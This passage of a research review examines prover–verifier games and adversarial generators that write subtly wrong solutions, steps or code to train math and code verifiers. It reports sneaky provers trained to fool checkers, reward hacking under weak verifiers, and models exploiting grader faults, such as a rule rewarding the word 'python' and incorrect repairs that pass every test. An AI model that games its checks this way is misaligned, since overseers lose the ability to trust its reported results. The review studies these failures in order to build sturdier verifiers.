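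The argument for a sneaky role depends on how well this robustness transfers between attackers. Verifiers from the main experiment became more robust to all three kinds of attacker, including the score-only one. Verifiers from the no-role arm only sometimes became more robust to the signed and gated attackers. This suggests that a sneaky prover finds weaknesses that a score-only prover misses, but the comparison is loose because the two arms had different stopping rules and Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions at just one verifier size.

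Large proof-writing systems have since taken the no-role approach. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model writes proofs for a verifier to score, and proofs that are hard to judge become new training data for the verifier. The verifier's score counts for 76% of the reward, and the other 24% depends on how accurately the model assesses its own proof. A model that reports a fatal flaw in its proof can earn at most 0.24, while one whose flaw the verifier misses can earn the full 1. The model therefore still has an incentive to get errors past the verifier, though a correct proof earns just as much.

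The proof writer in *DeepSeekMath-V2* also starts from the verifier's weights, so the two are the same size. In the no-role arm of Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a verifier as large as the prover gained less than mid-sized ones. The DeepSeek system still solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and mathematicians checked its highest-scoring proofs. These results are good evidence about the proofs the system selected after a long search, but they don't measure how much training a new prover would need to fool the verifier.

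The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M3 models to write proofs in a similar way. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier with several layers of defense, designed to accept as few wrong proofs as possible. MiniMax's own account of the paper lists false positives and reward hacking (high scores for work that doesn't deserve them) among the problems this kind of training has to handle. MiniMax also kept the flawed proofs from these runs, with the verifier's comments, and used them to teach a model to repair proofs, so it got useful flawed examples without training a sneaky prover.

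How soon a score-only prover goes wrong depends heavily on the verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models that learned to answer medical questions from a weak verifier and from a strong one. With the weak verifier, results on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gains, while results with the strong verifier were still improving at the end. Early in training, a panel of stronger judges rejected about 39% of the grading criteria that the weak verifier had newly begun to credit, and by the end they rejected about 64%. The pattern was the same for all three model sizes trained.

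*Checking the Checkers* reports mixed results for other verifiers. One that wrote out its verdicts in words was hacked, while one that only gave scores was not. Even with a fixed logic checker that had no learned parts, the measured reward diverged from the true reward after about 250 steps. According to the review, a verifier's systematic error becomes exploitable when the model in training can produce outputs that trigger it.

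A sneaky prover can look for those triggers before a useful model finds them by accident, though it may also find some that an ordinary model never would.

### The cost in accuracy

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on correctness alone, with no verifier, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of working each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. At about 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions were hitting the length limit.

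The helpful prover stayed readable but was less accurate than a model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the game produced half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee put accuracy at about 60% after the game and 80% after training on correctness alone. Together, these rough figures would put the starting model's accuracy near 40%.

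The tax matters only to someone who wants to use the helpful prover, since anyone who wants just the verifier or a supply of flawed solutions can discard that prover.

Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may overstate the tax. Their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so any pressure to write simply also limited how it could reason. They suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its working into a readable solution. They also say they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were more readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

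### A separate solver and translator

Kim and Lee built a version of this two-model design in February 2026. They train a solver for correctness and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's reasoning for the verifier, in one of two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. The sneaky translator is given the right answer and must argue for a wrong one. It can borrow the solver's reasoning or invent its own.

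This weakens the completeness that the game can guarantee. Kirchner and colleagues' definition requires the helpful prover to get every problem right, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the faithful translation whenever its answer is correct. They prove that the verifier and the translators are at a verifier-led equilibrium if and only if soundness and this weaker completeness both hold, and the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.

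The proof closely follows the one for the original game and also assumes that a perfect verifier is available. The new case is a problem that the solver gets wrong. Both translators must then write solutions with a wrong answer, and a sound verifier gives both solutions 0. Neither translator can score higher, because every other wrong solution also scores 0 and neither is allowed to switch to the right answer. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, and the sneaky translator must be wrong. The equilibrium therefore still holds when the solver makes mistakes.

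The reward used in training differs slightly from the one in the theorem. It compares each score with the scores of the other attempts in its group, and gives −2 to any text that scores at or below average or breaks its role. Of the four sneaky solutions in the earlier example, only the convincing wrong one would earn a positive reward, and the other three would get −2 each. The correct solution therefore gets the same reward as a clumsy fake, which places this reward between Kirchner and colleagues' signed and gated rewards.

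If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for being too convincing. But with four attempts per problem, this loss is at most about 1.7, so a below-average text still earns less. The translator earns the most reward by scoring barely above average. This discourages a very convincing defense of a wrong answer, but gives the translator no reason to make the error easy to see.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, for the solver and the translators. The verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, with about a fifth as many parameters, a far smaller gap than in the original experiment. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems for eight rounds. As in the original game, the models restarted from their base versions every round, but in the verifier's data each round counted twice as much as the one before.

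| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The scores of the solver and the full system differ by one test problem. This is expected, since the translator only has to copy the answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. There is little evidence on the more informative question of whether the translations are easy to check. Kim and Lee ran no test with human readers. They report that the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in round 2 than in round 1, which they take as a sign that the verifier had improved. They did not train separate attackers.

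One sample problem shows why accuracy is not enough. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, for a total of 168. Before training, the faithful translator writes a long-winded solution that includes the final sum, 42 + 126 = 168. By round 8, its solution is much shorter. It states that 42 books went out on the first day and 126 on the second, then gives the answer as 168, leaving the reader to add the two numbers.

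The sneaky translator's round 8 solution contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. Apart from wording, it differs from the faithful solution only in the final number, so a verifier has to finish the problem to tell them apart. The untrained solver also stopped at 126 when it was trying to solve this problem correctly, though a single example can't establish a pattern. At the start of training, the sneaky translator's solution reached 168, added another 42 to get 210, and ended with a claim that the verifier would be convinced.

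The 22.3% for the original game also needs careful interpretation. Kim and Lee changed several parts of the method, including the reinforcement learning algorithm, the verifier's loss and the prompts, and they showed the sneaky prover the right answer. They made some of these changes because training was otherwise too slow. They ended the run in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score in the time allowed. Their helpful prover gained only about a quarter as much accuracy as the solver, compared with half as much in OpenAI's experiment.

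They suggest that the missing scratch work may explain part of the loss. Their translator system used a solver that had already reasoned through the problem, while the prover in their version of the original game had to write its final solution straight away. A fairer comparison would let that prover think privately first. Without that comparison, the result supports separating solving from explaining, but we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the new game.

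### Code and search

Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o as a prover and GPT-4o-mini as a verifier on code. They took human-written solutions to Python problems and had GPT-4o-mini plant a subtle bug in half of them, keeping only bugs that made the program fail at least one test. The typical bug changed seven characters. Over eight rounds, they fine-tuned both models from scratch on the conversations from all earlier rounds, as Kirchner and colleagues had done with solutions.

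The provers here discussed existing programs with the verifier instead of writing their own, and the verifier then accepted or rejected each program. Every form of discussion that Hammond and Adam-Day tried beat a verifier trained alone. The two best forms, which let the verifier question one or two provers, improved accuracy by about 11%. Part of this lead came from a weak baseline, because the lone verifier became much more accurate once Hammond and Adam-Day fixed a fault in its training. All the bugs were planted, so the experiment did not test whether bugs that a prover had learned to write would have produced a better verifier.

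*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) adapts the two roles to a system in which a searcher collects evidence and a second model either answers from it or abstains. A sneaky searcher would supply enough evidence to answer, but in a form so hard to use that the second model wrongly abstains. Training against it would teach the system not to reject good evidence, whereas training against a sneaky prover teaches a verifier not to accept bad solutions. The researchers added noise to the evidence instead of training such a searcher. This avoids training another model, but noise, unlike a trained opponent, doesn't adapt when the second model learns to cope with it.

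## Training runs in which single reasoning steps are corrupted

A solution written entirely by a sneaky prover can differ from a correct one in length, method and tone, and a verifier can learn to recognise any of these differences instead of the error. SPC (Self-Play Critic), by Chen and colleagues, and APRM, by Juneja and colleagues, reduce this problem because their generators change only one step of a correct solution.

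In the pencil problem, the solution so far might read "5 × 12 = 60. A quarter of 60 is 15", and the correct next step might be "Mara has 60 − 15 = 45 left". The generator could replace that step with "Mara has 15 left". Both versions follow the same problem and earlier steps, so the verifier has to look at the step that changed.

In both projects, the verifier judges a step from the problem and the steps before it, so it never sees an error carried into later steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) includes these consequences by corrupting one step in a chain of symbolic deductions and recomputing every later step from the wrong result. This works only for reasoning that a program can redo.

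Corrupting single steps doesn't completely remove differences in style, because the sound and flawed steps still come from different sources. In SPC, ordinary solver models write the sound steps and the generator writes the flawed ones. In APRM, the sound steps come from the reference solutions to a set of competition problems. A verifier could do well in training just by telling the sources apart, so it is more informative to test it on solutions in which one model wrote both kinds of step.

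### SPC: a generator that starts from natural errors

Chen and colleagues started from PRM800K, a public collection of 800,000 model-written solution steps with human labels. At many points in these solutions, the collection includes both a correct and an incorrect next step. For each such pair, GPT-4 chose one of five error types (faulty logic, miscalculation, a misunderstood condition, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach) and explained how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one. They then trained the generator, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate 13,000 of these conversions, so it first learned to copy natural errors.

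The critic started from the same 7B model. It learned from about 21,800 short critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels.

In the game, three solver models wrote solutions, and the generator rewrote one step of each solution. A rewrite counted as wrong only if the solver could no longer reach the right answer from it. Chen and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which means they collected a batch of finished games before training on it.

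At first, the generator rarely won. Only 21.5% of its rewrites counted as real errors, and the critic missed 20.6% of those, so about 4 attempts in 100 succeeded. Chen and colleagues therefore balanced the generator's training data:

- 2,000 wrong steps that the critic missed, with a reward of +1 each
- 2,000 wrong steps that the critic caught, with a reward of −1 each
- 2,000 rewrites that failed to produce a real error, also with a reward of −1 each

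The average reward in this batch is −1/3. Training subtracts this average from each reward, so each success counts as +4/3 and each failure as −2/3 before the penalty for drifting.

In round 1, the critic trained on 6,400 of its own verdicts, half right and half wrong. In round 2, the updated generator played against the original critic, because the critic had got worse in an earlier attempt with both updated models. Chen and colleagues then retrained the original models on the data from both rounds.

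The final generator produced a real error in 33.6% of attempts, and the original critic missed 30.3% of these errors, so about 10% of attempts produced an error that the critic missed. The generator from round 1 had fooled the same critic 32.5% of the time, so the second round did not make the generator's errors harder for it to catch.

### How well SPC's critic caught natural errors

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three collections of human-labelled steps, half correct and half wrong, from model-written solutions. ProcessBench contains solutions from 12 models, and DeltaBench contains long reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1. Recall is the share of correct steps that the critic accepts, or the share of wrong steps that it rejects. A critic that guesses would average 50% across the two.

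| Recall (%) | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| PRM800K, average | 71.0 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| PRM800K, correct steps | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| PRM800K, wrong steps | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
| DeltaBench, average | 54.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| DeltaBench, correct steps | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |

On DeltaBench, the average rose while recall on wrong steps fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The original critic accepted 45.9% of correct steps and 36.0% of wrong ones, a gap of about 10 points. By round 2, it accepted 68.2% and 47.2%, a gap of 21 points. It had become better at telling correct steps from wrong ones, but also more lenient. This helps users troubled by false alarms but not those who mainly need errors caught.

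Most of the improvement on ProcessBench and DeltaBench came in round 1, when the original generator produced all the corrupted steps. That generator had imitated errors but had never trained against a critic. In that round, the critic gained 6.0 of its 6.9 points on ProcessBench and 3.9 of its 5.6 on DeltaBench, but only 1.8 of its 4.8 on PRM800K.

Round 2, the first to include learned flaws in the data, added 0.9 points on ProcessBench, 3.0 on PRM800K and 1.7 on DeltaBench. But it also roughly doubled the training data. A control run with the same amount of extra data from the original generator would have shown whether the learned flaws helped.

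Chen and colleagues also let the critic check each step while a solver was working, with up to five rewrites for a rejected step. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of all three solvers:

| Solver | Alone | With a PRM800K-trained verifier | With SPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% | 54.6% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.0% | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 92.3% |

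For two of the solvers, an existing process reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels helped as much as SPC did. SPC had a clear advantage only with the third, which writes much longer reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition with only 30 problems, that solver scored 52.6% with SPC and 53.8% alone.

### APRM: a generator without examples to copy

In APRM, the generator and the verifier both start from Llama-3.1-8B, and the generator has no human-labelled errors to imitate. It corrupts steps from the reference solutions to MATH, a collection of competition problems. The two models train in turns, each for five updates while the other stays fixed. The wrong steps in the verifier's training data come from both current and past generators, so that it doesn't forget how to catch earlier kinds of errors.

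APRM and SPC reward the generator identically except when the verifier catches an error, which earns 0 in APRM and −1 in SPC. SPC's rule therefore gives the generator more reason to risk an edit that may not be wrong. Suppose a crude edit is always wrong and always caught, while a subtle edit is wrong only 40% of the time but fools the verifier whenever it is wrong. The subtle edit averages −0.2 under both rules. This is better than the −1 that the crude edit earns under SPC's rule, but worse than the 0 it earns under APRM's.

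Juneja and colleagues illustrate the generator's progress with a problem about a die numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll.

After 500 training steps, the generator wrote that the die had three odd faces, although it listed only two. After 1,000 steps, it misapplied the rule by doubling every number. After 3,000 steps, it correctly found a probability of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then averaged the two equally to get 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is the weighted average, 2/9.

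The last error is much harder to spot than the first, but this is a single chosen example. The reference step shown with it only counts the odd and even faces, so the two later outputs are not small edits of that step.

### What APRM gained

Juneja and colleagues mainly tested the verifier by having it guide four solver models, with up to five attempts per step. The strongest trained baseline was ReST-MCTS, a process reward model trained on data from an automated search through possible solutions. The table shows APRM's lead over ReST-MCTS in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

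| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| JEEBench | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.1 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AIME25 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| AMC | 3.3 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Plain mean | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The overall gain is about 2.3 points, not the 3.4 that Juneja and colleagues state. They also report that their largest gain was 5.3 points on JEEBench, but the scores show a gain of 3.1 points there and 5.2 on OlympiadBench. On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training problems, APRM was slightly worse than the baseline.

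One printed average is clearly wrong. With Gemma-3-27B, ReST-MCTS has a printed average of 72.6, which is 12.6 points below APRM's. No common weighting of the five benchmarks could produce that gap, because APRM's largest lead on any of them with that solver is 6.4 points. Most of the other printed averages match a mean weighted by the number of problems, as inferred from the decimals in the scores. The same weights give 82.6 here, so 72.6 looks like a misprint. With these weights, the overall gain is 2.4 points. (The decimals also suggest that the AIME25 and AMC columns are swapped, since the scores under AIME25 fit a test of 83 problems and the AIME has 30.)

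The misprint affects the paper's conclusion that verifiers trained on fixed data can lose their value as solvers get stronger. Juneja and colleagues base this on ReST-MCTS falling 7.6 points behind a prompting method with Gemma-3-27B. With the corrected average, ReST-MCTS was 2.4 points ahead.

APRM had a larger advantage when Gemma-3-12B was trained with the verifier's scores as part of its reward. In that setting, APRM beat ReST-MCTS by 3.8 points on MATH500, 7.0 on JEEBench and 4.8 on OlympiadBench. This would make sense if APRM were harder to exploit, since a solver has more opportunity to find a verifier's weaknesses when it trains on the verifier's scores than when the verifier only guides it. But the comparison covers just one solver, and the published table has no error bars.

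The most direct test on natural errors used part of PRM800K, where APRM had the highest accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score. The evidence that APRM transfers to other subjects is weaker. On SciBench, a set of college science problems, it beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points, but with Gemma-3-12B it scored 43.2%, while a prompting method with no trained verifier scored 47.6%.

### Errors that APRM missed

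Juneja and colleagues found that APRM repeatedly missed errors in which a solver used a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, the solver had to decide whether the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges, where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. The solver used the alternating series test, and APRM accepted the argument. That test requires the sign to change with every term, but here the signs come in runs of three negative terms, then five positive, then seven negative.

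Juneja and colleagues themselves say the series converges conditionally, but it diverges. The terms in each run add up to about 2 in size, so the running total keeps swinging back and forth.

In the other case, three positive numbers add up to 3, and the task is to decide whether the sum of x/(1 + x²) over the three is at most 3/2. The solver used Jensen's inequality, which requires the function to be concave over the whole range. This function is concave only up to √3, but the numbers can be almost 3. The conclusion is still true because each fraction is at most 1/2. Checking the result would therefore not have exposed the faulty proof.

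Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator has difficulty producing such errors, perhaps because it is too small. If so, this illustrates the limit described in the theory section, that a verifier gets no training on flaws the generator never writes.

A larger generator also improved results more than a larger verifier did. But the larger model was Llama-2-13B, which is older than Llama-3.1-8B and generally weaker at mathematics, so greater ability may not explain the result.

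### A solver that tries to be right

In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on a solver's own attempts and gave no model a sneaky role. They cut each solution into slices of roughly 320 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the verifier judged whether each slice was sound. The solver earned 1 for a right final answer, plus the fraction of its slices that the verifier accepted. A solution with the right answer and eight of ten slices accepted would earn 1.8.

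The solver's mistakes are natural at first, but training on the verifier's score can shift them toward errors the verifier misses, as happened in Kirchner and colleagues' runs without a sneaky role.

The new slices have no trusted labels, so the verifier learns from two indirect rewards. One rewards it for distinguishing the solver's slices from slices of DeepSeek-R1's reference solutions, which can teach it to give a sound slice a low score because it came from the solver.

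The other reward, with half the weight, is for verdicts on each slice that match the correctness of the final answer. Suppose nine slices are sound and an error in the tenth makes the answer wrong. A perfect verifier would match the outcome on only one slice, while a verifier that rejected everything would match it on all ten. This reward therefore works against locating the error. Before this stage, the verifier had trained on slices labelled by another model, so it had already learned something about recognizing errors.

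The method raised a 7B solver's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.0% to 61.3%, and an 8B solver's from 43.7% to 53.7%. For the 7B solver, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 56.3%, adding a frozen verifier raised this to 58.6%, and continuing to train the verifier raised it to 61.3%. These figures measure the solver's accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that the verifier got better at finding errors.

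*RLAC* (2025) has a more direct measurement from a similar experiment on code. A frozen critic's detection accuracy fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the code generator trained against it, while the accuracy of a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. This supports the argument that a model's natural errors shift toward those a fixed verifier misses.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows why a critic needs an accurate explanation as well as a correct verdict. The problem defines a "wise number" as the difference between the squares of two positive integers and asks for the 2015th. The solver settled on 2687 without counting, and the verifier rejected the slice for that reason. The rejection was correct because the answer is 2689, but the verifier's explanation also wrongly described 1 as a wise number.

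### Successors in 2026

In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to corrupt solutions and to recover from the corruption. As the "polluter", it rewrites about a tenth of a correct solution and earns a reward if the solver, continuing from there, gets the wrong answer. As the solver, it earns a reward for reaching the right answer anyway.

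Li and colleagues then tested whether the model could find and explain the first wrong step in a given solution, using problems that it could reliably solve itself. The contest alone raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 18.2% to 26.9%, and adding guided repair raised it to 95.1%. In guided repair, the model compared the original and corrupted passages and wrote a short correction, then was trained to write the same correction when it saw only the corrupted passage. Most of the gain therefore appeared only when training used the original passage, which is available because the method starts from a correct solution.

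*Seirênes* (2026) uses misleading hints instead of corrupted steps. It rewards the model that writes the hints by how much they reduce the solver's success rate. If the solver succeeds 90% of the time without a hint and 40% with one, the reward is 0.5. If it succeeds only 10% of the time without a hint, the reward can't exceed 0.1, so the hint writer gains little from targeting problems the solver would probably get wrong anyway.

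*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses a similar contest between a generator and a detector, but for made-up claims. After one round, the detector soon has little left to learn from the updated generator's output, so the method uses several rounds.

Hard examples don't necessarily require a trained generator. The method in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) takes a later step from the same solution and presents it as the next one. In the pencil problem, "45 − 8 = 37" would come right after "5 × 12 = 60", before the step that calculates 45. The misplaced step has the same author as the rest of the solution and its wording is unchanged, so the verifier can't rely on traces of editing. It is less certain that the step is wrong, though, because a solver may legitimately skip a step. The method also produces only errors of order, whereas a generator can in principle produce any kind.

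## How each method checks that a generated flaw is a real error

A generator trained to fool a verifier succeeds when the labelling rule counts its rewritten step as wrong and the verifier accepts it. Subtle errors meet both conditions, but so do false flaws, which are sound steps that the rule counts as wrong, so training pushes the generator toward those too.

Suppose a verifier rejects 90% of real errors and accepts 95% of sound steps. The generator writes 100 steps that the rule counts as wrong, but 10 of them are false flaws, meaning the steps are sound. On average, the verifier accepts 9 of the 90 real errors and 9.5 of the 10 false flaws, so about half of the generator's wins come from sound steps. If the verifier improves until it rejects 99% of real errors, that share rises to about 91%, so training increasingly favors false flaws over real errors.

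False flaws also damage the verifier. Suppose a crude rule counts any departure from the reference text as an error. In the pencil problem, the reference step is "Mara has 60 − 15 = 45 left", and the generator writes "Mara keeps three quarters of 60, which is 45", which the rule labels wrong. If the training data contain this sentence 20 times in ordinary correct solutions and 80 times in the generator's output, the verifier minimises its loss by scoring it 0.2, so it will reject the same correct step from an honest solver. Its measured accuracy on the generator's output still rises, because the same rule labels that output. The generator then needs a new paraphrase, which the verifier also learns to reject.

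A labelling rule's error rate on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar pattern in ordinary reinforcement learning. A model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In a different experiment, on arithmetic tasks, a rule that wrongly rewarded the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model could learn to trigger that fault, which it could not do with the flipped rewards.

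### Matching the final answer

The final-answer check that Kirchner and colleagues use misses wrong steps that lead to the right answer. For example, a solver could write 60 − 15 = 55 and then 55 − 8 = 37. Both subtractions are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the solution counts as correct. The sneaky prover gains nothing from such a solution, but when the helpful prover writes one, the verifier learns to accept bad arithmetic.

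Juneja and colleagues give a less contrived example, in which a solver had to evaluate (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. The solver cancelled the common factor and got 5, which they treat as the correct final answer. But the cancellation divides by zero at x = 1, and 5 is only the limit. The baseline verifier ReST-MCTS accepted the step, while APRM rejected it.

False flaws arise when the program fails to recognise a right answer. According to *Checking the Checkers*, rule-based programs almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but on average they recognise only 86% to 93% of correct ones. On general science questions, they recognise only 35% to 58%. In one study, 16.4% of the answers that researchers had collected as wrong were right. A sneaky prover could exploit this by solving the problem correctly and writing the answer in a form the program can't read. This is harder with grade-school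 problems, because their answers are single numbers and Kirchner and colleagues' prompt specifies the format.

An error in the answer key can be exploited in the same way, because the true answer is then marked wrong and is also the easiest to defend. If the key gave 36 for the pencil problem, Kim and Lee's sneaky translator, which is given the key, could write a solution that defends 37, the correct answer.

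### SPC's continuation test

Chen and colleagues judge an altered step by its effect on the rest of the solution. The solver that wrote the original solution continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do.

*SCAN* (2025), a study of labels made this way, identifies their basic weakness as measuring the solver's chance of finishing correctly, not whether the step is correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that with only a few continuations, repeating the procedure can give a different number of successes. The table shows how often an altered step would produce no successes, whether or not it is wrong.

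| Solver's true chance of success after the altered step | No success in 4 continuations | No success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 44% |
| 25% | 32% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% | Below 0.1% |

SPC drops a step if even one continuation recovers from it, so a real error that the solver would notice and repair half the time almost never passes the test. Errors that don't affect the answer, such as a theorem used without its conditions, also fail. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) describes bad steps that a few continuations later correct, and SPC would drop these too. Dropping errors that solvers easily notice has an upside, since they are often the obvious ones. But the critic's training data will also lack some errors that it should report.

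The test can also count a correct step as an error. About 90% of SPC's training data comes from problems that the solver got right in only one or two of four attempts. Suppose the original step supplies an idea that the solver usually lacks, and the generator replaces it with a true but unhelpful remark. The solver would then have its usual chance of success, say 25%. It would fail all four continuations in 32% of cases, and the rule would count the remark as an error. A good critic would accept the remark, and the generator would win. The 75% condition doesn't prevent this, because an original step that supplies the missing idea is likely to meet it.

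Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but their generator's early training on copied human-labelled errors should make empty remarks less common. They show that the reward for passing the test matters. When they trained a generator without counting failed alterations as losses, 12.1% of its attempts passed, down from 21.5% before the contest began. It also fooled the original critic less often, 19.6% of the time instead of 32.5%.

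### APRM's comparison with a reference step

Juneja and colleagues label steps using fixed tests, without a language model. In the main text, they describe the tests as measuring similarity, matching nouns and numbers, and the order of logical operations. The appendix gives a longer and stricter list.

A candidate step must first resemble the reference step without copying it. It must be between half and twice as long, with a similarity score from 0.5 to 0.9 and an edit distance of at most 0.35. (Edit distance is roughly the share of characters that have to change.) Seven further tests then come out positive under these conditions:

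- The candidate's formula is not equivalent to the reference formula.
- Its numerical value differs from the reference value.
- It contains an illegal operation, such as division by zero.
- It uses a theorem whose conditions don't hold.
- Its units are inconsistent.
- Its names, numbers and operators overlap with the reference's by 50% to 95%.
- Its symbols play different roles from those in the reference.

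According to the appendix, a step counts as wrong only if all seven tests are positive. Read literally, this excludes nearly every error, since a sign error doesn't also involve dividing by zero, misusing a theorem and confusing the units. The miscounted die faces that Juneja and colleagues present as an early success would count as a correct step. Their featured late error, the unweighted average, would not reach the seven tests if the reference was the step printed beside it, because the two steps differ so much in length that this alone gives an edit distance of about 0.44.

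The actual program probably combines the tests in some other way, perhaps by counting a step as flawed if it has one clear mismatch. That would create false flaws, because a step can differ from the reference and still be sound. Suppose the generator changes "Mara has 60 − 15 = 45 left" to "Mara has 60 − 15 − 8 = 37 left". The edit distance is only 0.2 and the value has changed, but the new step is correct because it does two subtractions at once.

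Besides the generator's size, the tests may explain why APRM missed misused theorems. In the example with Jensen's inequality, the conclusion was true. If a reference step reached the same inequality, comparing formulas and values wouldn't expose the error, and only the test of the theorem's conditions could catch it. The appendix doesn't explain how a program would carry out that test. If the test usually misses such errors, the generator usually loses a point for writing one and learns to stop.

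APRM's results on PRM800K suggest that these problems did not ruin the training, but readers can't tell from the published rule how many of the generated "errors" were real.

### Code rewrites that change nothing

BugLab, an earlier system for Python code, does not check that its generated flaws are real errors. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) describe it in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*. They trained one model to choose small rewrites, such as swapping an operator, and another to find and undo them, and they counted every rewrite as a bug.

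Some rewrites are harmless, and these are the hardest to detect because the program behaves the same before and after. For example, Python's find function returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns anything lower, so it makes no difference whether the program tests for "equal to −1" or "at most −1". The trained detector still proposed replacing one with the other as a repair. It also flagged default settings, such as how many times a program retries a network request, where several values are acceptable. Allamanis and colleagues think many of the number changes in their training data were of this kind.

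Of 1,000 inspected warnings from the detector about published packages, only 19 pointed to real bugs. Much of that low number could be due to how rare such bugs are in published code. A more direct comparison used real functions whose bugs programmers had already fixed. One type of detector correctly reported no bug in 48% of them after training on random rewrites, but in only 33% after training on learned rewrites. Training on harmless rewrites could explain the drop, but the version trained on learned rewrites also located more real bugs, so it may just have been more likely to report a bug.

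Running tests on the code, as Hammond and Adam-Day did, removes many false flaws, but only if the tests are right. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 61.9% of one set of model-written tests wrongly rejected a known good program. Weak tests let buggy code pass, so real flaws are discarded. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed every test.

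### Proofs and arguments without an answer key

A proof has no final answer to check, and a prose argument may concern a question with no agreed answer. When there is an agreed answer, an argument can be labeled flawed if its conclusion contradicts that answer. Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, and a smaller model accepted 6% of the plain defenses and 9% of the more strategic ones. An answer key is enough to confirm that a conclusion is wrong, but it can't be used to detect a bad argument for a true conclusion.

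Another option is to start from a sound text and record each change. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, did this with reference solutions to olympiad problems. They prompted a model to plant errors that should lower the grade by a chosen number of points out of seven, then had the same model criticise and revise the result. Experts graded 50 of these proofs. The intended grade was within one point of the experts' grade for 83%, but more than two points off for 10%. Such a gap can mean that a planted error damaged the proof less than intended, or not at all.

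A recorded change is therefore not proof of an error. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) describes one-line edits to real proofs, such as replacing "closed interval" with "open interval", and warns that the data can be noisy. If a proof says that x lies in the closed interval from 0 to 1, and so x² is at most 1, changing "closed" to "open" leaves the argument valid. A generator trained on such labels would be rewarded for finding harmless changes, as BugLab's is. Flaws made by editing also stay close to an existing proof, so the data leaves out solutions that take a wrong approach from the start.

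Expert review can handle both problems. Recchia and colleagues had experts review the flaws that models had introduced, rewrite some of them, and describe what was wrong. But experts are too slow to score every attempt in a reinforcement learning run, so they can only check samples. Experts also disagree with each other. On the 48 flawed proofs that Ospanov and colleagues made by hand, two annotators gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time. The paper cites agreement of only about 90% even for right-or-wrong grading in mathematics competitions.

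Language models can judge every attempt, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The contest can then produce only flaws that the judges catch and the verifier misses, along with sound passages that the judges reject. Adding judges helps less than expected. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models provide only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

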